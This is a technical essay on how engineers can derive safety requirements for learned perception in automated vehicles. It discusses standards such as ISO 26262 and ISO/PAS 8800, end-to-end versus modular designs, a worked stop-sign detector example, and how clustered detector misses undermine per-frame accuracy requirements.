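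A technical report contains no requirements that a manufacturer could comply with, so ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. BSI, the British standards body, says the series is needed because existing cross-industry standards do not fully cover safety-critical AI, which makes such AI hard for companies to adopt. Part 1 will set requirements, and engineers are to use it with the functional safety standards for their field, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry for *Artificial intelligence*. The series was still a draft then, and carmakers could not yet claim conformity with it.

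### What explanations of a vision model can support

Interpretability research tries to remove the second kind of opacity. It often produces heat maps, also called saliency or attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a particular result. A map that highlights a detected pedestrian's legs and torso is reassuring. If it highlights the kerb instead, the detector has probably learned that pedestrians tend to stand near kerbs, and may miss one in the middle of the road.

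This kind of explanation is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. One bad heat map is enough to show that something is wrong, but a good one covers only a single image, and a safety requirement covers every image the car will meet. If reviewers examine maps for 1,000 randomly chosen images and find nothing suspicious, they can conclude at best, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of similar images would produce a suspicious map. Testing also gives this kind of statistical result, and it does not show the reviewers what rule the network follows.

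The maps may also be wrong. According to TR 5469, explanations of black-box models are always incomplete, and their correctness depends on the technique, the image and the training data. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations, which reflect how the model reached its result, from justifications, which a program has learned to phrase as a person might. They accept only explanations in a safety argument, because a convincing justification may have nothing to do with the model's internal process.

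Another approach is to build a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the whole network, and to inspect that model instead. If the tree agrees with the network on 98% of images, inspecting it does not explain the network's behavior on the other 2%, which could include the dangerous cases. A tree large enough to imitate a pedestrian detector may also be too large to understand.

Recent work on risk assessment still treats the problem as open. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner analysed five weaknesses of camera-based perception in a vehicle that drives itself at least under limited conditions. They used a hazard analysis based on ISO 26262 and a parallel analysis of security threats. One weakness was lack of explainability. The resulting hazard is that engineers cannot validate or debug the model,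 so failure modes stay hidden until the car is on the road. They rated controllability at C3, the worst class, because the driver would not know that anything was wrong. Their safety goal is that engineers can monitor and trace perception failures.

Pavlitska and colleagues also acknowledge that lack of explainability is not directly hazardous, and this seems the better description. Two detectors that give identical outputs for every image would cause the same accidents, even if engineers could read the internals of only one. But engineers could have discovered the readable detector's faults beforehand. Opacity therefore belongs with the evidence for a requirement, not with the hazards from which engineers derive it.

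Interpretability can still contribute to a safety argument. It helps developers choose between models and find bad training data, and it can help investigators work out what went wrong in an accident if the car recorded the images. It can also support a claim that a test succeeded for the right reason, which Salay and Czarnecki wanted to make a requirement. It can't yet replace inspection, because a reviewer can't use a heat map or an imitation of the network to determine what the detector will do with an untested image.

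### The argument for "yes"

Anyone using preliminary architectural assumptions to set safety requirements for such a detector must do so without inspecting its internals. The argument that this is possible has six premises and starts from how carmakers already handle a supplier's secret code. They state their requirements at the boundary of the part and rely on evidence from outside it.

1. Perception is an element with a boundary, so engineers can say what goes into it and what comes out.
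2. Engineers can derive a requirement at that boundary from the safety goals and from assumptions about the rest of the vehicle, such as its braking distance and its other sensors.
3. The assumptions cover the ways in which the element fails.
4. Engineers can confirm the assumptions from outside, without knowing how the network reaches its results.
5. Where they cannot confirm an assumption, other elements of the vehicle can carry the safety requirement instead.
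6. When an assumption turns out to be false, the people responsible find out and correct it in time to prevent harm.

If all six are true, engineers can set a requirement for a learned detector in the concept phase and have good reason to rely on it later. The first two are enough to write the requirement, but relying on it also takes the other four. The comparison with secret code is weakest for those four, because someone at the supplier has read the secret code and compared it with a specification. Nobody has done this for a trained detector, so tests, other parts of the vehicle and later corrections have to make up for that.

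## Whether perception is a separate component

The argument that perception is a separate component starts from the premise that it is an element with a boundary. Engineers can allocate a requirement such as "report every pedestrian within 80 metres" only to an element that has an output for reporting pedestrians. That output also needs a stated meaning that stays the same when developers retrain the model. Older driving systems have such an output, but some of the newest can drive without one.

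### The modular design and its object list

A modular system divides driving among separate parts. Detectors find objects in raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). Fusion merges detections of the same object from different sensors. Tracking links them over time, which gives each object's velocity and keeps the object on record while a parked van briefly hides it. The planner uses the resulting object list to choose a path, and the controller turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration.

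Each entry in the list typically gives an object's class, position, size, orientation and velocity at a stated time. Suppose an entry describes a pedestrian 32 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left of the car's centreline, walking to the right at 1.4 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s arrives in 3.2 seconds, when the pedestrian should be about 3.5 metres to the right and out of the way. If the pedestrian is actually walking at 0.4 m/s, they will be almost exactly in front of the car. The planner cannot detect this error because it relies on the velocity in the list. It also treats any space without an entry as free.

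Because every field in the object list has a physical meaning, engineers can set tolerances for it before training a detector. How much an error matters still depends on the planner. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a method that probes a planner with hypothetical objects to find the parts of the image that matter to its decisions. Precision fell by 14 to 22 percentage points when the regions found for a straight-path braking controller were reused for one that follows curved paths. A requirement on the object list therefore includes an assumption about the planner that will use it.

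### End-to-end driving and the recommendation of 2017

In end-to-end driving, one trained network maps sensor data to a path or directly to the controls. Its stages exchange learned features, which are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. Training adjusts the stages together until these numbers are useful for driving. A given number might rise when a pedestrian is near but have nothing to do with pedestrians after the network is retrained, so an engineer cannot write a requirement for it.

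Salay and colleagues considered end-to-end learning in 2017, using the example of a network that steered directly from raw sensor data. ISO 26262 treats a software architecture as a hierarchy of components, which helps assessors understand a complex system and lets them build a proof about the whole from proofs about the parts. They argued that an end-to-end network has no independently developed units. Researchers might find a group of connections that acts as a lane detector, but that structure emerged in training, and a slightly different training set could change it arbitrarily. They therefore recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only at the component level.

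Their reason applies to structure that nobody imposed on the network. It is weaker where developers train one of the outputs on labelled objects, because the labels give that output the same meaning after every retraining. Salay and colleagues acknowledged that keeping machine learning inside components is not enough either, since an architecture could consist of a single huge component. Allocating a requirement depends on whether perception passes anything with a fixed meaning to the driving decision.

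Some recent designs have no separate perception stage. *Perception in Plan* (2025) presents a network that plans a path step by step and processes the relevant part of the scene at each step, so perception never finishes before planning starts.

### How developers describe their systems

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology to carmakers, comes closest to the modular design. Its *Compound AI* (2025) divides driving into sensing, planning and acting, each with its own models, and adds a layer of explicit safety rules that the system does not have to learn.

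Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, combines the two approaches. A diagram by Tsui (2026) in *ML at Waymo* shows both objects and learned features passing from the part that processes sensor data to the part that generates the path. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company can train the whole chain together, and the explicit objects let it check safety while the car is driving. A separate onboard layer then checks the path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as "AI-based", though it enforces fixed physical limits and traffic laws.

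NVIDIA says that in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driver must supervise, an end-to-end system does most of the driving while a conventional one runs in parallel as a safeguard. Soares describes a similar arrangement in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, for a car meant to support driverless taxis.

Wayve sells end-to-end driving software to carmakers, as Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* explains. One customer, Nissan, is combining Wayve's software with its own perception technology, which uses lidar, in its next driver-assistance system, due in Japan in fiscal year 2027, according to S&P Global's *Nissan unveils ProPILOT featuring AI in Ariya prototypes for urban navigation*.

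Tesla has gone furthest from the modular design. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, said in a 2025 talk that one network takes in camera video and other sensor data and produces the next action, without explicitly perceiving vehicles or road boundaries. The network can output these, but in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) called such outputs auxiliary, because "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions". In June 2026, in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) said that Tesla used them for debugging. Each car has two chips that run copies of the same networks and cross-check each other. By then, Tesla had shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles, so the premise that perception is a separate component already fails for a product in wide use.

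Developers disagree about whether pure end-to-end systems are safe. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at Waymo, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that such systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its operating scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, and Axios points out that strict safety standards would favour the company with the longest record.

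Tesla has raised a serious objection to a separate perception stage. Elluswamy called the interface between perception and planning ill-defined, and said it can lose critical information and makes uncertainty hard to pass on. For example, if an object list has no class for puddles, the planner has no basis for steering around one. An object list loses information because it is short and its fields have fixed meanings, but these properties also allow engineers to write requirements for it.

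### Whether an auxiliary output constrains the decision

Supporters of end-to-end driving can reply that the network may output an object list as well as a path. Developers usually train such a network to minimise a combined error:

total error = planning error + λ × perception error

Here λ is the weight given to perception. Engineers could require the object output to detect a certain share of pedestrians and test it like any other detector. However, the formula scores the path and the object list separately, and neither term penalises a path that runs through a listed pedestrian.

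A planner may gain little from having the object output. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) reports a baseline driving score of 83.6 with auxiliary perception training and 82.6 without it. The planner could still have learned about objects from the images, but it evidently could score well without listing them.

The most direct evidence concerns Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes a short explanation of what the car should do and then generates a path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) reports that the path generator reads the internal features of every layer of the model that processes the images and writes the text. It does not receive an object list.

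*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo et al., 2026) tested a driving model on pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier trained on the model's visual features scored 0.998 at telling whether the obstacle was there, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle. In a separate test on recorded drives, removing only the car's own recent motion from the inputs changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking only the cameras.

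The model did no better when it could replan as it approached a stopped car. Adding one to 24 scenes reconstructed from real drives raised the share of runs with a frontal collision from about one in four to about four in five. Gentle braking, at no more than 1.4 m/s², would have been enough to stop in time.

These rates probably don't carry over to ordinary roads. On recorded real scenes, only 2.5% of the paths entered an object's space, although most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb and none required braking. The experiment still answers the question about auxiliary outputs, because it shows that a network can contain almost perfect information about an obstacle and still produce a path that fails to avoid it. A car can therefore meet a detector requirement and still be unsafe.

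Other models have similar weaknesses. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, degraded or scrambled the visual input of a different driving model. Some of these changes hardly affected its driving, while others seriously affected safety.

An output that agrees with the driving also may not influence it. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the text that driving models write before they choose a path. The text from one model, ORION, usually matched what the car did. One replacement text shortened ORION's planned path by 0.44 metres on average. But shuffling the words of that text shortened the path by almost as much, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the meaning of the text evidently made no difference.

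Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty simulated road, false text about a car ahead reduced the distance the model drove in about six seconds by 20 metres. When the researchers added a real obstacle but kept inserting text saying that the road was clear, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, though it still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. Errors in an output that influences the driving decision can therefore affect that decision.

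This seems to conflict with Cercola and colleagues' finding that swapping the text had less effect on the planned distance than any other change they tried. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because false text about a car in Nguyen and colleagues' work shortened a single plan by only about 0.4 metres over two seconds. The large effect built up because the false text continued during the drive.

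An engineer who wants to rely on an auxiliary output therefore needs a second requirement, that the path responds correctly to what the output reports. Testing this requires intervening in the network. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did so with SparseDrive, a planner that uses the features of detected objects, by deleting one object's features at a time and recalculating the path. Across 81 frames, objects that could physically affect the car had on average 9.5 times as much influence on the path as those that could not. But in individual frames, an irrelevant object sometimes shifted the path as much as a relevant one.

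### Tying the path to the objects

Developers can strengthen the connection between perception and planning during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) uses the perception outputs as training signals for the planner, a link that the combined error above lacks. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) adds a branch that plans from the surroundings alone and so cannot simply extrapolate the car's own motion. Both methods make the path more likely to depend on the scene, but neither guarantees it.

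Cercola and colleagues intervened while Alpamayo was generating a path, steering its path generator away from an obstacle without retraining it. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that hit it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. At sites new to their method, they estimated the position from the model's own features, and the share fell from 65.0% to 11.7%.

A third option is to check the finished path against the object list and reject it if it hits a listed object. A requirement on the object output then constrains the decision, even if the planner never uses that output. But the check cannot catch a path that hits a pedestrian missing from the list. It may also accept ghost braking, because a car that stops for no reason does not hit any listed object ahead.

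### When the boundary is the whole driving function

If no signal inside the network has a stated meaning, engineers have to move the component boundary outward to signals that do, namely the sensor data that go in and the path or control commands that come out. This does not affect the safety goals, because they don't specify a technical solution. Engineers can still make architectural assumptions about the cameras, computers and brakes, and allocate requirements to them.

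Developers could require the planned path to stop the car before any stationary obstacle in its lane whenever braking at 3 m/s² would stop it in time. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs 16.7 metres to stop at that rate, so it would have to stop for an obstacle 25 metres ahead. Testers know the obstacle's position from labels or the simulator, so they can check the path without knowing what the network detected.

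*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also begins with requirements for the whole automated driving system and then breaks them down into requirements for elements. It accepts that some elements, usually in perception, will fall short of their requirements, as long as a later statistical validation covers the shortfall. For an end-to-end system, engineers could keep the top-level requirements and the statistical validation, but they could not break the requirements down below the level of the whole network.

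Safety work is harder when perception is not a separate component. A network that serves several safety goals normally has to meet the most stringent ASIL among them, because it has no smaller parts that could take a lower one. Retraining can change any of its behaviour, so the team has to renew its evidence for the whole driving function. In a modular system, the team could first check a new detector by the object list it produces.

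Failures are also harder to diagnose. When a car drives into an obstacle, the network may have failed to register it, the path generator may have been unable to produce a safe response, or the information about the obstacle may have had too little influence on the path. These causes need different repairs, and Cercola and colleagues point out that standard driving scores do not distinguish them. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) includes the ability to trace a failure to a specific component among its criteria for choosing a design, and rates modular systems strongest for safety-critical uses.

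Checking the path while the car is driving reintroduces a perception boundary, because the checking software needs obstacle positions and has no labels to supply them. If a carmaker adds a separate safety channel with its own object list, engineers can allocate perception requirements to that channel. The premise that perception is a separate component then holds for the safety channel, but not for the network that does most of the driving.

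## Deriving a detector's requirement from assumptions about the vehicle

The second premise of the argument for "yes" is that engineers can derive a perception requirement from the safety goals and assumptions about the rest of the vehicle. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) follows a camera-based stop-sign detector from the vehicle's needs down to the training images, so readers can check this premise step by step. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the example for BSI.

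ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), uses the term "encompassing system" for the system that contains an AI system and passes safety requirements to it. Here, that is an automated driving platform. The specification leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level work under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It sets no detailed requirements, on the grounds that AI has too many uses in vehicles and changes too quickly, so each project has to find its own figures and argue that they are good enough.

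### The assumptions about the vehicle

In the example, a camera films the road and software cleans up and resizes each image. The detector draws boxes around signs and labels them. These results and data from other sources go into a database of objects, which a decision component uses to decide when to brake.

The derivation starts from the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs it passes in that distance gives the allowed probability of missing any one sign. For example, if a car passes 200 signs in 1,000 miles and may miss an average of 0.02 signs, it may miss one sign in 10,000. The 200 and 0.02 are illustrative, as Hawkins gives neither figure.

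The first figure has no obvious source. Hawkins attributes it to an analysis in line with ISO 26262, but an ASIL sets the rigour of development and does not specify how many signs the detector may miss. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, identifies the same gap in ISO/PAS 8800. The specification assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into figures for the AI component, but existing standards do not explain how to do this for Level 3 systems.

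The BMW framework works backwards from injuries to a limit on system failures. In one of its simplified examples, a car meets a partly blocked lane once every 50 hours. If it does not react, it always crashes, and one in ten of these crashes is fatal. To keep deaths from this scenario below one per billion hours, the system may fail in at most five of every ten million encounters. The inputs are all facts or estimates about traffic and accidents, not about a neural network.

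Getting from a missed sign to a requirement for the detector takes further assumptions:

| Assumption | What it affects |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's top speed | How far the car travels while it reacts and brakes |
| Its braking on bad roads | How far ahead the detector must find the sign |
| The camera's frame rate | How many images the detector receives of each sign |
| The number of detections that the decision component needs | How many of those images the detector may get wrong |
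| Filtering of bad images | How dark or noisy an image the detector has to cope with |
| Data fusion, for example with the car's GPS position | How many false detections the vehicle can tolerate |

Hawkins names all six but gives no values for them, so readers cannot recalculate the requirements that follow. The example still shows what kind of information each requirement depends on.

The software's filter may reject an image that is too dark or comes from a damaged camera, and the vehicle may then switch to a safe state. If rejected images do not count as frames, the detector's score covers only the images that passed. In thick fog, a detector could then score very well while the decision component receives hardly any results. The team therefore has to state which images count as frames and set a separate limit on how many the filter may reject.

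### The three requirements

Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements for the detector.

- **Detection.** It shall correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- **False detection.** Where there is no stop sign on the path, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **Position.** It shall place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

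The false-detection limit is ambiguous. It may mean that in more than 99% of frames without a sign, the detector must not report one. It may also mean that the detector must not report a sign with more than 99% confidence, in which case a detector that reported a non-existent sign in every frame at 98% confidence would comply. Hawkins presumably intends the first meaning, which matches the form of the detection requirement.

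Even then, the limit allows a false detection in one of every hundred frames. At 30 frames per second, this is 18 a minute, so the car can't brake for each one. The decision component has to wait for several detections of the same sign. If false detections are independent from frame to frame, the probability of three in a row is one in a million. But Hawkins's examples of what the detector might mistake for a stop sign are trees and advertising boards, and a board that looks like a stop sign in one frame probably still looks like one in the next.

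The position limit exists because a sign may apply to a different lane, such as a motorway exit. Whether a detector meets the limit can depend on how the test treats time. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) notes that testers may timestamp each result with the moment the sensor recorded the data, which leaves out the computing time. At 50 km/h a car covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so a delay of that length alone causes an error larger than the limit unless the software corrects for the car's own movement.

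### How many frames the car has

With a few assumed values, the detection requirement can be compared with the original aim of not missing signs. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s². Its stopping distance is

13.9 × 1 + 13.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 46 metres.

If the detector first receives a usable image of the sign at 80 metres, the car has 34 metres left in which to confirm it. This takes 2.4 seconds, or about 73 frames at 30 frames per second. Changing the assumptions about the vehicle changes the result considerably:

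| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Frames left to confirm the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 3 m/s² | 46 m | 73 |
| 50 km/h | 2 m/s² | 62 m | 38 |
| 60 km/h | 3 m/s² | 63 m | 30 |
| 70 km/h | 3 m/s² | 82 m | none |

At 70 km/h, the 80-metre range is too short for any detector, however good. An engineer can work this out in the concept phase with simple arithmetic, and this part of the derivation is the same as it would be for a radar or a brake.

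If the detector misses exactly 5% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of missing a sign in all 73 frames is 0.05 to the power of 73, or about 10⁻⁹⁵. Even if the decision component needs a detection in more than half of the frames, it fails to confirm a sign only about once in 10²⁸ approaches. Under these assumptions, requiring 95% detection per frame is far stricter than necessary.

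The result is very different if the misses cluster on particular signs. Suppose the detector recognises 95 of 100 signs in every frame and never recognises the other five, perhaps because they are faded or partly behind a branch. The detector is still correct in 95% of frames and meets the requirement, but the car drives past one stop sign in twenty. If the car passes 200 signs in 1,000 miles, the detector misses ten, which is 500 times the limit in the illustration above.

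An even worse case is possible, because the requirement also counts frames recorded too late for the car to stop. A car that stays at 50 km/h records about 173 frames over the 80 metres, and only the first 73 leave enough room to stop at the assumed rate. If all the misses fall within those 73 frames, the detector can recognise one sign in nine too late and still be correct in 95% of frames. Distant signs cover few pixels, so misses may well be concentrated in those early frames.

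### Whether misses cluster

A detector's errors probably cluster in time, because a trained detector that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same image, and consecutive images of a sign are nearly the same. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes detections at nearby moments as highly correlated.

Motro and Ghosh illustrate the effect with a car that a lidar detector had been following and then missed three times in a row, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Software that treats misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, would calculate an 11% chance that the car was still there. If the software allows for persistent misses, the figure is 87.5%. Allowing for persistence improved tracking for all three detectors they tested, which supports their description.

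The independence assumption can enter a safety argument without anyone stating it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of a pedestrian detector that has to be 80% accurate. It concludes that the system compensates for errors in single images by taking a majority vote over consecutive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If every error persists through all five frames, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as without a vote.

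In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) stated the assumption explicitly and used it in a full calculation. They considered a car travelling at up to 40 km/h towards a stopped car, with a lidar detector that processed ten frames per second. The tracking software kept a car on record until the detector had missed it nine times in a row. They found by simulation and calculation that braking then had to be interrupted for about five more frames to cause a crash. A crash therefore required at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

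The measured miss rate was 5.2% in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raised the rates used in the calculation to 6.7% and 11%. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is about one in 90,000 for ordinary scenes and one in 500 for crowded ones. Combining these probabilities with how often the two kinds of scene and the stopped cars occur gave a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ on the probability that any given frame ends in such a crash.

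If every miss counted as a crash, the same inputs would give about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Allowing for the many frames in which the detector could see the car lowers the result by a factor of about 700, and most of that reduction depends on assuming that misses in different frames are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably go on missing it. If one stopped car in a thousand were of a kind the detector never recognised, the probability of a dangerous series of misses in an approach would rise from about 1 in 10,000 to at least 1 in 1,000.

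Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reused this calculation for a camera detector but did not lower the miss probability to account for repeated frames. They treated every missed stopped car as a crash and obtained a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. Their detector missed more, in about 23% of cases, but most of the difference comes from not assuming that misses in successive frames are independent. Their approach is safer but probably far too pessimistic, because a tracker does bridge short gaps in detection.

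In a close parallel from aviation, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs as they taxi. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. An earlier analysis had used the aircraft's speed, its braking, a three-second pilot reaction and a detection range of 85 metres to calculate that each decision would be based on 12 images. Pai required at least six detections among the 12 and calculated that the detector could then miss up to 12.4% of images if misses were independent. Pai set the limit at 10%.

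If misses at that rate are independent, the system fails to confirm about one sign in 20,000. If each miss lasted for all 12 images, it would fail to confirm one in ten, which is 500 times the limit of 2 in 10,000. Pai admits that the images are not independent, but defends using the assumption to set the requirement, though not to verify it. That defence is stronger because the 10% is not the only requirement. Pai also keeps the limit as a requirement on the whole component and wants tests on realistic image sequences, which would expose clustered misses.

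Hawkins also starts from a probability per sign, but the detector's requirement is only about frames. The difference is easy to overlook because 95% sounds demanding. The planner also gets no signal that anything is missing, as *TRIM* (2026) points out about missed objects in general.

### From three requirements to one metric

Developers need a figure they can calculate for a trained model, so Hawkins combines the three requirements into one: the mean average precision for stop signs shall be at least 0.90. This measure reflects missed signs, false detections and position because it depends on recall, precision and the overlap between predicted and labelled boxes.

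A detector can nevertheless reach 0.90 and violate each of the three requirements:

- **Detection.** Suppose a detector finds 90% of signs without any false detections and never finds the rest. The area under its precision-recall curve is 0.90, but the vehicle needs 95%.
- **False detection.** The area covers every possible confidence threshold, whereas the car uses only one. If a detector finds 95% of signs and gives every real sign a higher score than every false one, its mean average precision is 0.95, no matter how many false detections have lower scores. With the threshold set too low, the car could receive false detections in far more than 1% of frames.
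- **Position.** Overlap in the image says little about distance in metres. Suppose the software estimates distance from the size of the box, and the box is 20% too small in both directions. The overlap is still 0.64, which passes the common threshold of 0.5, but the car places a sign that is 40 metres away at 50 metres. To keep the error within 1.2 metres at a distance of 80 metres, the overlap would have to be about 0.97.

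The vehicle has three separate limits, but a single score lets a surplus in one make up for a shortfall in another. Hawkins speaks of an "acceptable trade-off" between the measures and warns that a team must understand how they combine. But if safety requires meeting both the limit of more than 95% of frames and the limit of no more than 1% false detections, the team can't trade one off against the other.

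Hawkins asks the team to justify that the threshold satisfies all three requirements by calculating distances from the video images and showing that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. This would prove that the overlap test rejects no acceptable box, but for a safety argument the team needs to prove that the test rejects every unacceptable box, including one that puts the sign ten metres too far away.

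Model selection later corrects some of this, because developers again consider missed signs and false detections separately. They train many candidates, discard those below 0.90, and choose among the rest by weighing the two kinds of error by their effects on the vehicle. But the 0.90 threshold does not guarantee that any of the remaining candidates meets all three limits.

Salay and colleagues avoid the combined score by counting only the errors that matter in a particular hazardous situation, such as failing to detect the car directly ahead. Each resulting metric can be traced to a hazard. For the stop sign, the simplest equivalent would be to report the three original measures separately, at the threshold the car will use.

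### From the metric to the training data

A second machine-learning requirement states where the 0.90 must hold. It covers four levels each of rain and fog, four states of glare, three levels of ambient light, three degrees of obstruction and three degrees of damage to the sign. The team derives the requirements for its images from these conditions and from the intended use. Hawkins gives five examples:

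1. The images shall be representative of those from the vehicle's own camera.
2. All signs shall be ones found on UK roads.
3. Each labelled box shall contain the entire sign, even if something hides part of it.
4. There shall be equally many samples of each type of sign.
5. The samples shall represent every viable combination of the listed conditions.

The example uses about 52,000 images from Germany, covering 43 types of sign. The team removes signs that do not exist in the UK, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and leaves out some of the many speed limits. It adds synthetic images of heavy rain because the dataset has too few.

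The fifth requirement is demanding because its listed conditions can combine in 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 ways. If the images were spread evenly across the types of sign, each type would have about 1,200, fewer than one per combination. Some combinations are impossible, but covering most of the rest would still require synthetic images.

A team could satisfy all five requirements with single photographs, each of a different sign, because none of the requirements specifies sequences of images from the same approach. With such a collection, the team could measure that the detector misses 5% of images, but not whether those misses would fall on the same signs. That question matters most for the vehicle, and the derivation leaves it out before training begins.

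Hawkins tested the selected model in artificial haze and reports that it keeps a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Checking each haze level separately is better than averaging over all weather, because an average can hide poor results in fog behind good ones on clear days. If the detector falls short, the team has to tell the developers of the encompassing system, who might restrict the car to lighter fog.

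### How companies set such requirements

Engineers usually derive the requirement iteratively rather than in one top-down pass. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends basing AI safety requirements on inputs that include a safety analysis of the AI system and any functional insufficiencies that emerge in operation. Neither is complete in the concept phase, so the first version of a requirement is provisional.

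For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. Most worked in or with the Swedish car industry, at companies including Volvo, Scania, Polestar and Zenseact. The paper uses "requirements debt" to mean requirements that are incomplete, inconsistent or out of date and that somebody will have to fix later.

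Some of the answers match the first half of the stop-sign derivation. One researcher said that engineers calculate the reaction time from different scenarios, including the vehicle's speed and how long it takes to stop. A solution architect described calculating accuracy for all the scenarios, after which "you take the worst scenario". This is stricter than using an overall average. If a detector is right in 98% of frames in daylight, 96% in rain and 90% at dusk, its worst-case accuracy is 90%, so it fails a 95% requirement that it might have passed on average.

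By contrast, a machine-learning engineer said that a new version may do worse in some respect if that is "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This conflicts with a requirement derived from stopping distances, although it is a reasonable way to develop a product, since retraining seldom improves everything. If a new version of the detector finds more signs in rain and fewer at dusk, its mean average precision may rise while the car becomes less safe at dusk. Only an engineer who knows the vehicle-level reasons for the requirement can judge whether that is acceptable.

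Saeeda and Abraham describe two ways such requirements go out of date. In what they call semantic drift, the written requirement no longer matches what the retrained model does. A validation backlog builds up when software updates arrive faster than the team can check them. Hardware changes have similar effects, because a new camera can alter the resolution, range and field of view on which other requirements depend. In the stop-sign example, replacing a camera that runs at 30 frames per second with a 15 fps one would halve the 73 frames, but the 95% in the document would stay the same.

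The study does not report how any company derived a particular number, and 16 interviews cannot show how common each practice is. It suggests that practitioners are familiar with the vehicle-level reasoning, and that keeping it connected to a model that changes every few weeks or months is harder than doing it the first time.

### Stating the requirement for a whole approach

The team could avoid the assumption about clustering by setting the requirement per sign instead of per frame. For example, the requirement could be that, in at least 9,999 of 10,000 approaches, the detector and the confirmation logic shall together confirm the sign before the car is 46 metres away. A detector that never recognises faded signs would fail this requirement if more than one sign in 10,000 were faded, regardless of its score on single frames.

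The BMW framework similarly measures each sensor channel's performance by the minimum distance at which the system locates an obstacle accurately enough. A long run of misses shortens this distance, so the engineers do not need to know how the misses are distributed over the frames. They also keep the distance as a continuous value rather than reducing it to pass or fail, because a late detection can still lower the speed of a collision.

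Engineers can also write requirements about sequences of frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) presents a formal language for this purpose. One of its examples requires a car driving towards the vehicle in the current frame to have been present in the previous one. A team could use such a rule to limit consecutive misses of the same sign, for instance to no more than ten.

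The second premise therefore holds as far as the requirement for a whole approach to a sign. Speed, braking, reaction time and the acceptable number of missed signs determine how early and how reliably the car must recognise a sign, and engineers can work this out without looking inside the network. But the figure of 95% of frames protects the car only if misses are spread over many signs. That is an assumption about the network's errors, and no fact about the vehicle can support it. Using a mean average precision of 0.90 further assumes that the three kinds of error balance out in a way that suits the car.

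Stating the requirement per approach makes the 73 frames of one sign a single trial, so the team needs to test the detector on many more signs than if each frame counted as a trial.

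## Contracts between perception and the rest of the vehicle

Engineers can work out which perception errors the rest of the vehicle can tolerate, then rule out the others, so that they don't have to guess how a detector's misses will cluster. They need models of the planner, the brakes and the vehicle's motion, but they can treat the network as a black box. This is the strongest form of the premise that engineers can derive a perception requirement from the vehicle.

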